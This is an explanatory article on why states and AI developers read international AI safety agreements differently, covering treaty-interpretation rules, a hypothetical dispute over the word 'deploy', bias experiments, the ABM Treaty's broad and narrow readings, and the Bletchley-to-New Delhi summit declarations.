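# Divergent interpretations of international AI safety agreements by the states and developers that sign them

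## International AI agreements and the legal rules for reading them

International AI agreements are texts in which governments, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), or both set out what they will do about AI's risks. Most date from November 2023 or later. That month, governments endorsed a joint declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary pledges on severe risks. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened the first AI treaty for signature. The EU added a code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models in 2025, and the presidents of the United States and China reached an understanding on military AI in November 2026.

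Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012), in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, start from the premise that no legal text is ever free of doubt about its scope, so anyone who applies a rule must first interpret it. The people who apply AI agreements mostly work for the signatories, meaning the states and companies that have put their names to an agreement, whether or not it is binding. Two signatories can therefore read the same sentence differently and each believe that it is complying. How much their readings can differ depends first on the kind of text.

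### Five kinds of text

| Kind of text | Who signs | Does it bind? | Who may rule on its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration (Bletchley, 2023) | Governments | No | Nobody |
| Leaders' understanding known only from readouts (Shenzhen, 2026) | Nobody in public; two presidents agreed | Neither government has published binding terms | Nobody; each government gives its own account |
| Company pledge (Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024) | AI developers | No | Nobody; each company reads its own pledge |
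| EU general-purpose AI code of practice (2025) | AI developers | Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds signers and non-signers alike | The European Commission in supervising the code; the EU's Court of Justice on the Act |
| Treaty (Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, 2024) | States and the EU | Yes, for those that ratify, once it is in force | No court; a conference of the parties may recommend a reading |

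A political declaration is a text that governments publicly endorse but that creates no legal obligation. The Explanatory Report to the Council of Europe's AI treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political declarations that inspired the negotiators. A readout is a government's own published account of what was said and agreed at a meeting. If outsiders know of an understanding only from readouts, they have a separate version of it from each government that attended.

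The last column does not follow the order of legal force. The public authority behind the voluntary EU code can reject a company's reading of what it must do, while the Framework Convention, a treaty, has no such authority. Under the Convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, a Conference of the Parties may make recommendations on interpretation, and states that disagree must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. The Council of Europe describes these recommendations as joint opinions that have no legal force but that the parties should take into account in good faith. It also says that its Explanatory Report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

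### Signature, ratification and the state of the AI treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets the general rules for how treaties become binding and how to interpret them. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the provisions as customary international law, which binds states without ratification. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, also treats the convention's articles on interpretation as customary law.

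Some treaties bind a state as soon as its representative signs. Others, including the Framework Convention, also require ratification, the act by which a state establishes internationally its consent to be bound. Between signing and ratifying, a state has only the duty in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It need not yet adopt any of the treaty's measures, and it can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party.

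Most signatories of the Framework Convention have not yet ratified it. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's status table for the treaty, lists 21 signatories as of October 2026. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan; the most recent was Albania, in June. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). China could not sign because it took no part in the drafting. States that did not take part can join only by invitation, after the treaty enters into force.

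The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not toward the three required from member states, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If all four ratified on 15 December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Until it does, the treaty has no parties in the Vienna Convention's sense, because Article 2 of that convention reserves the term for states for which a treaty is already in force. The Council of Europe's web page nonetheless lists the EU under "Parties".

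*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, discusses why governments have been slow to ratify the convention. It draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a treaty in form but so far works as a signal. Governments gain reputation by signing, while ratification may require a parliamentary vote, legal review and new domestic rules. The article adds a more political reason. Entry into force would start the work of the Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the text and could in time build shared expectations of what it demands. If this is right, governments are reluctant to ratify partly because they don't want other governments to help interpret the text. The article presents this as a possible motive and cites no government that has admitted to it.

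### Articles 31 to 33, applied to one clause

Suppose two states, A and B, have ratified a treaty with this clause: "No Party shall deploy an advanced AI model before independent testing for severe risks." A national laboratory in A runs an untested model on its own servers for six months to write software for its staff. Nobody outside the laboratory can use the model. B protests, and A replies that "deploy" means "release to the public" and that it has not released the model.

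Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The article is headed "General rule of interpretation", in the singular, and lawyers treat these elements as parts of one operation, though it is easiest to discuss them one at a time.

Good faith rules out some readings. A could not relabel every model a "prototype" to leave the clause with no effect. But an honest reader could hold A's actual position, so good faith does not rule it out.

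The ordinary meaning of "deploy" is of limited help. Software engineers deploy a program when they put it into operation, whether on their own servers or a customer's. That favours B, but many people in the AI industry also use the word for release to customers, which favours A.

Context includes the rest of the treaty's text, with its preamble and annexes, any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and any related instrument that one party made and the others accepted. Suppose another clause of the treaty obliges each party to publish a summary when it "releases" a model. The drafters chose "deploy" instead for the testing clause, so they probably meant something wider. A might answer that the preamble mentions only the safety of "users", but B can reply that the laboratory's staff are users.

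If the treaty's stated aim is to prevent catastrophic accidents, its object and purpose also favour B, since a model could cause an accident from inside a laboratory. But the same argument, if extended, would forbid A to train the model at all, which neither state agreed to.

Under Article 31(3), the interpreter also takes account of any later agreement between the parties on the treaty's meaning, later practice that establishes their agreement on it, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between them. If A and B had both submitted test reports on internal models for three years, B would have come close to winning. Reports from B alone would show only how B reads the clause. Under Article 31(4), a term has a special meaning if it is established that the parties intended one. A could try to prove that the negotiators used "deploy" as a technical term for public release.

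Under Article 32, the negotiating record and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty are only supplementary means of interpretation. An interpreter may use them to confirm a meaning already reached, but may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Negotiating records often don't settle the meaning. For example, if a draft of the clause read "deploy, including for internal use" and the negotiators struck out the last four words, A will argue that they decided against covering internal use, and B will argue that they thought the words unnecessary.

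Under Article 33, when a treaty is authenticated in several languages, each text has equal authority unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one of them prevails. The interpreter presumes that the terms mean the same in every text. Suppose the French text of the clause uses *mettre à disposition* ("make available"). If the other articles do not remove the difference in meaning, the interpreter must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, considering the treaty's object and purpose. "Make available to any user, staff included" would reconcile them, and it would cover the laboratory's conduct. Real treaties can have this problem too. The English and French texts of the Framework Convention are equally authentic, and the Council of Europe had to correct the French text in April 2025, seven months after the first states signed.

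B has the better case on these facts. But Articles 31 to 33 establish only which materials count and how they relate to one another, and they give no one the authority to decide between the two readings. A can work through every step honestly and still keep its original reading, and the disagreement stays unresolved unless the two states have agreed on a procedure for disputes.

### Texts outside the Vienna Convention

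Most AI agreements are not treaties, so the Vienna Convention does not formally govern them. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. The Bletchley Declaration is a written text between governments, but it is a political statement that creates no legal obligations. The Seoul commitments and the EU code fall outside this definition because their signatories are companies. The Shenzhen understanding would also fall outside it if the two presidents put nothing in writing, and even a written version would need an intention to create legal obligations. Article 3 preserves any legal force such agreements may have on other grounds.

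The International Law Commission, the UN expert body that prepared the draft of the Vienna Convention, has begun to address part of this gap. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents five draft conclusions from the Commission's drafting committee. They concern written agreements between states, international organisations, or both, that do not as such create rights or obligations under international law. The committee deliberately used "participants" instead of the treaty term "parties".

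The committee distinguishes binding from non-binding texts by the common intention of the participants. A statement in the text that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, but the committee did not make it conclusive because other provisions might contradict it. A document's title does not settle the question either. In 2017, the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya was a treaty. Signatories can therefore disagree about whether their agreement is binding before any dispute over its wording arises. Fife also reports that the committee left to its commentary the case in which one participant regards a document as non-binding and the other does not.

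This work does not help interpret company pledges. The committee dropped the phrase "other entities" from a draft because readers might have taken it to include private bodies. The EU code can at least be read in the context of EU law, whereas the Seoul commitments have no agreed method of interpretation. People who argue over a declaration or a pledge will still appeal to ordinary meaning, context and purpose, because careful readers do that with any text, but a signatory that ignores those considerations breaks no rule of treaty law.

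Non-binding texts can still affect how states read binding ones. According to Fife, some committee members pointed out that an agreement need not be binding to count as later practice in interpreting a treaty. If A and B had both endorsed a summit declaration that described internal use as deployment, B could cite the declaration under Article 31(3).

### Divergent interpretation, change of policy and breach

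A signatory may act in a way another did not expect because the two read the text differently, but there can be other causes. A divergent interpretation occurs when two signatories attach different meanings to the same agreed words, so that one thinks an act is permitted and the other thinks it is forbidden. The quarrel between A and B is an example. Real cases are harder to document, particularly for informal deals. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) reports that several informal US-Chinese deals collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to. The article does not examine each deal, so it is evidence that the problem occurs but does not identify the words that caused it.

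When a signatory changes its policy, it understands the agreement's words as it did before but no longer wishes to follow them. For example, UA.NEWS's *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture* reports that Russia, which had joined the European convention for the prevention of torture in 1998, formally left it on 1 November 2026. Russia did not have to take any view of what the convention means in order to leave.

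A signatory breaches an agreement when it does what the text forbids, or fails to do what the text requires, while still bound by it. Russia did this before its withdrawal, according to the Council of Europe. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the convention's committee received many reports of torture in places of detention, and the Russian authorities refused to cooperate with it, although cooperation is a duty of membership.

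The three cases differ in whether the two signatories would classify the same act differently under the agreed words. They would in A and B, but not in the case of Russia's refusal, unless Russia can show that it understood the duty to cooperate in some other way. Different conduct also does not prove that states read an agreement differently. The Framework Convention lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. Overheid.nl records that Norway will apply the treaty's own principles to them and that Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Norway and Ukraine would each classify the other's choice as permitted.

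The Shenzhen understanding is a harder case. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the agreement in two ways. He says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. An AI system that shot down a single drone without human involvement would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds the account of Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", a condition that an off switch might satisfy.

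The evidence is not enough to call this a divergent interpretation. Xinhua's sentence reports what Xi proposed, not what he and Trump agreed, and the two governments have no agreed wording to interpret differently. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. The understanding is ambiguous for now, and it may lead to divergent interpretations once one side acts on it.

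Signatories also do not always answer the question honestly. A state that has knowingly broken an agreement has a strong reason to claim that it read the text differently, since a misunderstanding does it less harm than a broken promise. The claim is more credible if the state announced its reading before the dispute began and applies the same reading to others. If B's laboratory had instead run an untested model internally and A had protested, A's narrow reading of "deploy" would look like an excuse.

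## How one text comes to have several readings

That kind of excuse works only if the wording is ambiguous enough to allow it, and most agreements contain some ambiguity. Negotiators create some of it on purpose. New technology adds more, as do the different languages and legal systems officials use to interpret a text. Readers also tend to favour their own side's interpretation, often without noticing.

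### Wording that negotiators leave open

Constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators deliberately leave open so that parties who disagree can all sign. A standard example is Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in November 1967, after the Six-Day War. It lists Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" among the principles of a future peace. The drafters left out "the" before "territories", since specifying how much land was meant would have lost them the support of one side or the other. Israel reads the phrase as requiring withdrawal from some of the land, and Arab governments read it as requiring withdrawal from all of it.

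*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study of why states keep or break treaties, gives several reasons why negotiators accept ambiguous wording. Sometimes they foresee an issue but cannot resolve it in the time they have, so they use wording that each party can read in its own way. Sometimes they prefer to set a general direction and trust the people who will apply it. Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits the allies to "maintain and develop" their capacity to resist attack, but gives no spending figure. Chayes and Chayes consider the treaty remarkably durable, but the allies have argued for decades about how much spending the article requires.

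When an agreement gives its parties an explicit option, as the Framework Convention does on private companies, every party knows that the others may choose differently. With constructive ambiguity, only the negotiators are certain to know that they disagreed. Officials who inherit the text ten years later may sincerely believe that it has one meaning and take the other side's reading for bad faith.

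### Terms that technology overtakes

Drafters also choose words that are clear at the time but become unclear later. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, *con objetos de comercio*. Much later, Costa Rican boats began to carry tourists. Nicaragua argued that *comercio* covered only trade in goods, as it had in 1858. In 2009 the International Court of Justice decided for Costa Rica on this point. The Court presumed that the two states had intended the term's meaning to develop, because the term was generic and the treaty had no end date, and commerce now includes carrying tourists.

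Lawyers call it evolutionary interpretation when a treaty's words are read in their current sense. *The Means of Interpretation Admissible for the Establishment of the Intention* (2014) argues that this method is hard to reconcile with the common view that the Vienna Convention's general rule left no place for the parties' intention. Whatever its basis, the method lets a party credibly argue either for what a word meant at signature or for what it means now.

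With AI, the two dates may be much less than 150 years apart. Suppose states A and B from the earlier example agree that their testing clause covers internal use. The laboratory in A tests a model, then runs five hundred copies of it as a team that divides up tasks and checks its own work. B says the team needs its own test because it can do things the single model could not. A replies that the clause applies to "an advanced AI model" and that the laboratory has tested the only model involved. If the drafters had never seen such a team, neither the text nor the negotiating record is likely to settle the dispute.

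### Translation and domestic law

The French text of Resolution 242 uses *des territoires occupés*, which most readers take to mean "from the territories", and so from all of them. The drafters made the English text deliberately ambiguous, but that ambiguity nearly disappears in the French. A treaty written in only one language can also be read in different ways. The San Juan treaty had only a Spanish text, yet two Spanish-speaking states disagreed about whether *objetos* meant "goods" or "purposes", and the Court chose "purposes".

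The most awkward word in AI agreements may be "safety". Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". An English speaker who reads a pledge on "AI safety" probably thinks of accidents and loss of control. A Chinese official who reads the same pledge in translation could just as correctly think it also covers cyberattacks, or online content that the state considers dangerous.

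Officials also interpret a text through the law they practise at home. Chayes and Chayes note that American law reserves the word "treaty" for agreements that the Senate has approved, while international usage includes many that a president concludes without the Senate. An American official who says that an agreement is "not a treaty" may therefore be right under American law but wrong in international usage. They also note that American courts use negotiating records much more freely than Article 32 of the Vienna Convention suggests. Mortenson's *The Travaux of Travaux* challenges the conventional view that the convention discourages the use of drafting history. While the strictness of Article 32 remains in dispute, two lawyers can work in good faith from the same file and reach different answers.

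Domestic law also decides whose acts count as the state's. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the post-war decades, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese imports, lawyers in the Nixon administration arranged for private Japanese producers to limit their own sales. The United States imposed no quota, though the producers had good reason to expect one if they refused. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this violated GATT. Similarly, a state that had promised to ensure the testing of AI models could point to a pledge from its developers instead of passing a law.

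### Readers who have a side

The causes so far lie in the text or in the reader's training. Experiments suggest that a reader's interests also affect interpretation, even when both sides have the same papers. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 49 pairs of business students the file of a lawsuit over a road accident. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, who claimed $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages and guessed the award made by a judge who had read them too. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

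In the 26 pairs that received no further instruction, the plaintiffs' guesses exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The researchers asked students in the other 23 pairs to write down the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. In those pairs the average difference was only $4,676, and 4% failed to settle. The students earned money or marks for accurate guesses, so the gap was probably not a bargaining tactic. Warning people about the bias does not seem to help. In earlier work by the same group, students who learned about it expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

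The size of the effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication of a 1995 experiment by Babcock's group, in which some participants learned their role before reading the case and others afterwards. Those who knew their role first settled less often, as in the original, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still regard the replication as a success. They also found that the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements. Outside the laboratory, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports signs of the same bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

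A damages award is mostly a question of fact, whereas a dispute over a treaty's wording is a question of law. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) examines something closer to a question of law. In a classroom exercise, 391 American law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument of a real insider-trading case. Spamann randomly assigned them to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or sit as a justice, and afterwards asked them who would win. More than half of the government's advocates predicted a government victory, compared with less than a fifth of the defendant's advocates, with the justices in between. Most students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. In two of the semesters, a random half also saw a reminder to answer as neutral observers, but it made no detectable difference.

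A lawyer who has seen a treaty's negotiating record must disregard it where Article 32 does not allow its use. In *Does exposure to preparatory work affect treaty interpretation?*, Shereshevsky and Noah (2017) tested whether exposure to this preparatory work changed how students on international law courses and experts in international law read a treaty when the rules did not allow them to use it. It changed the students' readings, but they found no such effect among the experts. They suggest that experts may be better able to discount irrelevant information.

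That is encouraging for agreements that specialists interpret, though failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. In a reply in the same journal, *Experimenting with International Law*, Dunoff and Pollack (2017) call the study pioneering. They consider whether the exposure caused the difference and whether the result would hold outside an experiment, and they suggest how later work could increase confidence on both points. The second point calls for some caution, because ministers and company executives also announce readings, and few of them are experts in treaty law. An expert who can ignore a forbidden document may still favour a client, a bias that Spamann measured, though only in students. The five experiments in *Inside the treaty interpreter's mind*, which compared laypeople with international lawyers, offer preliminary evidence that moral considerations also influence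 how people read treaties.

### A model of two readers

A simple model shows how interests and honest differences combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured its quantities in a real dispute. Put the possible readings of a clause on a scale from 0, the narrowest, to 10, the widest. Each party picks the reading *r* that minimises

(*r* − *p*)² + *k*(*r* − *m*)²

where *p* is the reading it prefers, *m* is the reading it thinks neutral, and *k* is the cost of straying from *m*, for instance to its reputation. Setting the derivative to zero gives *r* = (*p* + *km*)/(1 + *k*). This is an average of the two readings in which *m* has *k* times the weight of *p*.

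In the example of A and B and the word "deploy", A wants to use models freely inside its laboratories, so its *p* is 0, while B's is 10. Their honest estimates of what a neutral reader would say, *m*, are 3 for A and 7 for B. If *k* is 4, A settles on (0 + 4×3)/5 = 2.4 and B on (10 + 4×7)/5 = 7.6. The gap between them is 5.2, which also follows from the gap of 10 in *p* and the gap of 4 in *m*, as (10 + 4×4)/5. If A and B agreed that the neutral reading was 5, they would choose 4 and 6, and the gap would be 2.

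| Cost of straying (*k*) | Gap if their neutral readings differ by 4 | Gap if they agree on the neutral reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 99 | 4.06 | 0.1 |

The gap in the middle column stays above 4 however large *k* becomes, because the formula is equivalent to 4 + 6/(1 + *k*). Raising the penalty for a dishonest reading makes each party more faithful to what it thinks the text means, but the parties think it means different things. To close the remaining gap, they need something that changes *m*, such as a shared definition or a ruling that both accept. Raising *k* can even widen the gap. If A and B wanted the same thing but had neutral readings 4 apart, they would agree at *k* = 0 and differ by 3.2 at *k* = 4.

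The model treats *m* as fixed, but the experiments give reason to doubt this. When Spamann's students gave their opinion of how a court would rule, the side they had been assigned had already influenced that opinion. In the model's terms, *m* drifts towards *p*, and a penalty for dishonesty does not correct the drift because the reader is being honest. Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case seems to move *m* back.

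### Does ambiguity explain non-compliance?

If honest readers can differ this much, some of what looks like cheating may be disagreement about the text. Chayes and Chayes make this argument about treaties in general. They assume that states tend to comply with what they sign, but concede that nobody can test either this assumption or the opposite one, that states comply only when it suits them. They support their assumption by noting that states need not accept a treaty that conflicts with their interests, and that officials save effort by following a settled rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages each time.

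On this view, states rarely violate agreements deliberately. Apparent violations usually result from ambiguous language, a state's inability to do what it promised, or the time that social and economic changes take. Chayes and Chayes compare these causes to defences in a trial: if the other parties accept the defence, there was strictly no violation. But usually, as in the quarrel between A and B, nobody has the authority to rule on the defence. Chayes and Chayes think nearly all the violations that Washington accused Moscow of each year were open to argument in this way, the exception being the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

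Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but object to what Chayes and others conclude from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts mistakes at concerts in two districts, finds no difference and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose the treaties they sign and may avoid those they would be tempted to break.

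Downs and colleagues focus on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, so high compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence of how states would behave under deep ones.

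The historical evidence supports both sides in part. Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the great powers' warships from 1923. They agree that it was ambiguous in places, since it left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined. But the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, as did an Italian cruiser, and no reading of the treaty explains a false announcement. Two of their other examples are weaker. They count the American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as violations because each displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. The US Navy justified the difference with a clause that allowed an extra 3,000 tons on existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack. This stretched the clause, but it was still an interpretation of the treaty. They also cite the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began to build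 it in 1937, after leaving the treaty, so its size reflects a change of policy.

Clear wording does not guarantee compliance. The parties to the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution never disagreed about what it required, but some still missed their targets. Ambiguity is therefore only one of several possible explanations when a party appears not to comply.

The argument about depth also applies to ambiguity. A signatory can read a vague promise as a description of what it already does. If every signatory does so, they will all comply and have no reason to compare their readings. A record of perfect compliance with a vague AI pledge would therefore be weak evidence that the signatories agree on what it means. Deeper agreements would be a harder test, because each party has more to gain from a convenient reading. In the model, deeper agreements push the two values of *p* further apart.

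### How a difference surfaces

Two readings can coexist for years if nobody acts in the area where they conflict. Sometimes the difference appears as soon as the parties announce what they agreed, as it did in the American and Chinese readouts of November 2026. More often it appears when officials turn the text into national rules and have to replace a general word with a number or a test. Chayes and Chayes give an example from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which applied to the re-entry vehicles of long-range missiles but not to those of shorter-range missiles. American officials distinguished the two by characteristics such as speed and angle of re-entry, which the treaty does not mention.

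If a government keeps its rules secret, the other side can learn how it reads an agreement only from its conduct. The first US-Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification, the process by which each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement. The United States put opaque shelters over its missile silos while crews worked on them. It called them environmental shelters, so it could say that they were there to keep out the weather and that it was not deliberately hiding anything. Negotiators settled the matter in 1979 with a second agreement, which banned shelters that impede verification.

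Accusations make the parties' readings public but do not show whether those readings are sincere. States have very rarely violated disarmament treaties openly since 1945, according to *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*. North Korea claimed to be in full compliance and offered a series of excuses even while it was refusing access to international nuclear inspectors.

Readings can also diverge when a later government reinterprets an old text. This is the hardest case to classify, because a new reading can achieve much of what a change of policy would, without the embarrassment of withdrawal. Chayes and Chayes observe that officials who dislike a treaty usually argue about its language, since anyone who openly proposes violating it must work hard to persuade others.

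### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It limited defences against long-range missiles because the two sides believed each would have less reason to build more missiles if neither could shield itself. Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter such missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article III allowed each side a few of these at fixed sites on land. Article V banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

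The negotiators knew that other technologies, such as lasers, might one day replace interceptor missiles. Under Agreed Statement D, which accompanied the treaty, the two sides would discuss specific limits on ABM systems based on "other physical principles" if such systems appeared. This raised little controversy for eleven years. Then, in 1983, President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence, including space-based weapons.

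On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in a television interview that the treaty permitted the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had prepared the argument. This interpretation became known as the broad reading, and the earlier one as the traditional or narrow reading.

| Provision | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
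|---|---|---|
| "Currently consisting of" (Article II) | Gives the 1972 examples of a wider category | Limits the definition to 1972 technology |
| Article V | Bans development and testing of space-based systems of any technology | Bans them only for 1972 technology |
| Agreed Statement D | Applies to new technology at fixed sites on land, which a party may develop and test but not deploy without agreement | Is the only rule on new technology anywhere, and restricts only deployment |
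| Test of a space-based laser as an ABM weapon | Forbidden | Permitted |

Supporters of the broad reading made a serious textual argument that the negotiators would not have needed Agreed Statement D if the treaty already covered future technology. Defenders of the traditional reading answered that Article V does not apply to fixed sites on land, so the statement was still needed for those sites. They could add that the word "currently" in Article II has no purpose if the list there is complete. Sofaer maintained that the text was ambiguous and turned to the classified negotiating record, as Article 32 permits in such cases. By his account, the American delegation had sought a ban on future space-based systems, but the Soviet delegation had never accepted it. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, and the Soviet government both rejected the broad reading.

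Eight days after McFarlane's interview, Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise. The administration considered the broad reading fully justified, but its research programme would stay within the traditional one. From then on the two signatories disagreed about whether the treaty allowed testing a laser in space, but their conduct did not yet have to differ.

Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, reviewed the dispute and presented his findings in speeches on three successive days in March 1987. He examined what the Nixon administration had told the Senate in 1972, how the two governments had behaved since, and the negotiating record. He found that the Senate had approved the treaty on the traditional reading and that later American practice was consistent with it. He judged that the negotiating record also supported that reading, despite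 some ambiguities. Nunn argued that a president could not give a treaty a different meaning from the one the Senate had approved. Sofaer's side replied that the Senate's understanding did not bind the Soviet Union, so the United States might hold itself to a stricter treaty than the Soviets had accepted. This argument has some force in international law, where one party's internal statements are poor evidence of a common intention, but it left Nunn's constitutional point unanswered.

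Congress then insisted that tests conform to the traditional reading. In 1988, the Senate approved a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles on the condition that the United States would interpret it according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared at the time.

The traditional reading also needed interpretation. It prohibited tests of ABM "components" in space, and someone had to decide what counted as one. Chayes and Chayes report that the Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the missile defence programme, to check each proposed test against detailed internal rules. The unit usually concluded that the device could not work as a component, for example because it had too little power. By their account, the officials applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and outsiders could not necessarily observe the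 design limits the unit relied on. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis.

In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the traditional reading of the treaty was the correct one. Two administrations eight years apart had reached opposite conclusions about what the treaty allowed, although both governed the same country and read the same text in the same language, unchanged since 1972. This suggests that the readers' aims explain much of the difference. The Clinton administration also had little to lose by returning to the traditional reading. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and two months earlier the Pentagon had closed the Strategic Defense Initiative's office and turned its attention to ground-based defences.

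In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required for withdrawal, and the United States left it in June 2002. His administration wanted to deploy interceptor missiles in numbers and places that even the broad reading did not allow, so a new interpretation would not have been enough.

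## What the agreements are for

The preamble of the ABM Treaty stated the reason for limiting missile defences. Declarations on AI are less helpful for interpretation because most list several aims without ranking them. Governments can therefore endorse the same text for different reasons.

Signatories can have different reasons for signing an agreement without interpreting it differently. Differences in interpretation are hard to detect in political declarations because these forbid so little. The clearest sign would be one signatory calling an act consistent with a declaration and another calling the same act contrary to it. A minister who praises only one of a declaration's aims at the signing has shown a preference, which may or may not reflect a different interpretation.

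### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments adopted declarations at four AI summits between 2023 and 2026.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Main stated aims |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | Identify the risks of the most capable AI models together, and build national policies to deal with them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU. China endorsed neither | Safety, innovation and inclusivity, as connected goals |
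| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU, but not the United States or the United Kingdom | Wider access to AI, trustworthy and sustainable AI, good effects on jobs, and coordination of international governance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations at first, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | Spread AI's benefits, support economic growth, and promote secure and trusted AI through voluntary cooperation |

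The emphasis of the summit agreements moved from danger to benefit, and the meetings' names changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The governments changed policy as a group by writing new texts with new aims. A state may therefore have read both texts correctly if it endorsed the Bletchley text because it feared the most capable models and the New Delhi text because it wanted economic growth.

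Identifying a difference of interpretation requires comparing signatories of the same text. The Bletchley Declaration is the best place to look because its signatories said a good deal at the time. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, presented it as an agreement among the leading AI powers on the urgent need to understand such risks. In London on the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris argued for a broader idea of safety, with examples including an elderly patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Both could find support in the text, which also mentions bias, privacy and human rights.

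Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI. Two weeks earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Those limits were contrary to the declaration if equal access was part of its purpose, but unaffected by it if the purpose was to manage dangerous models.

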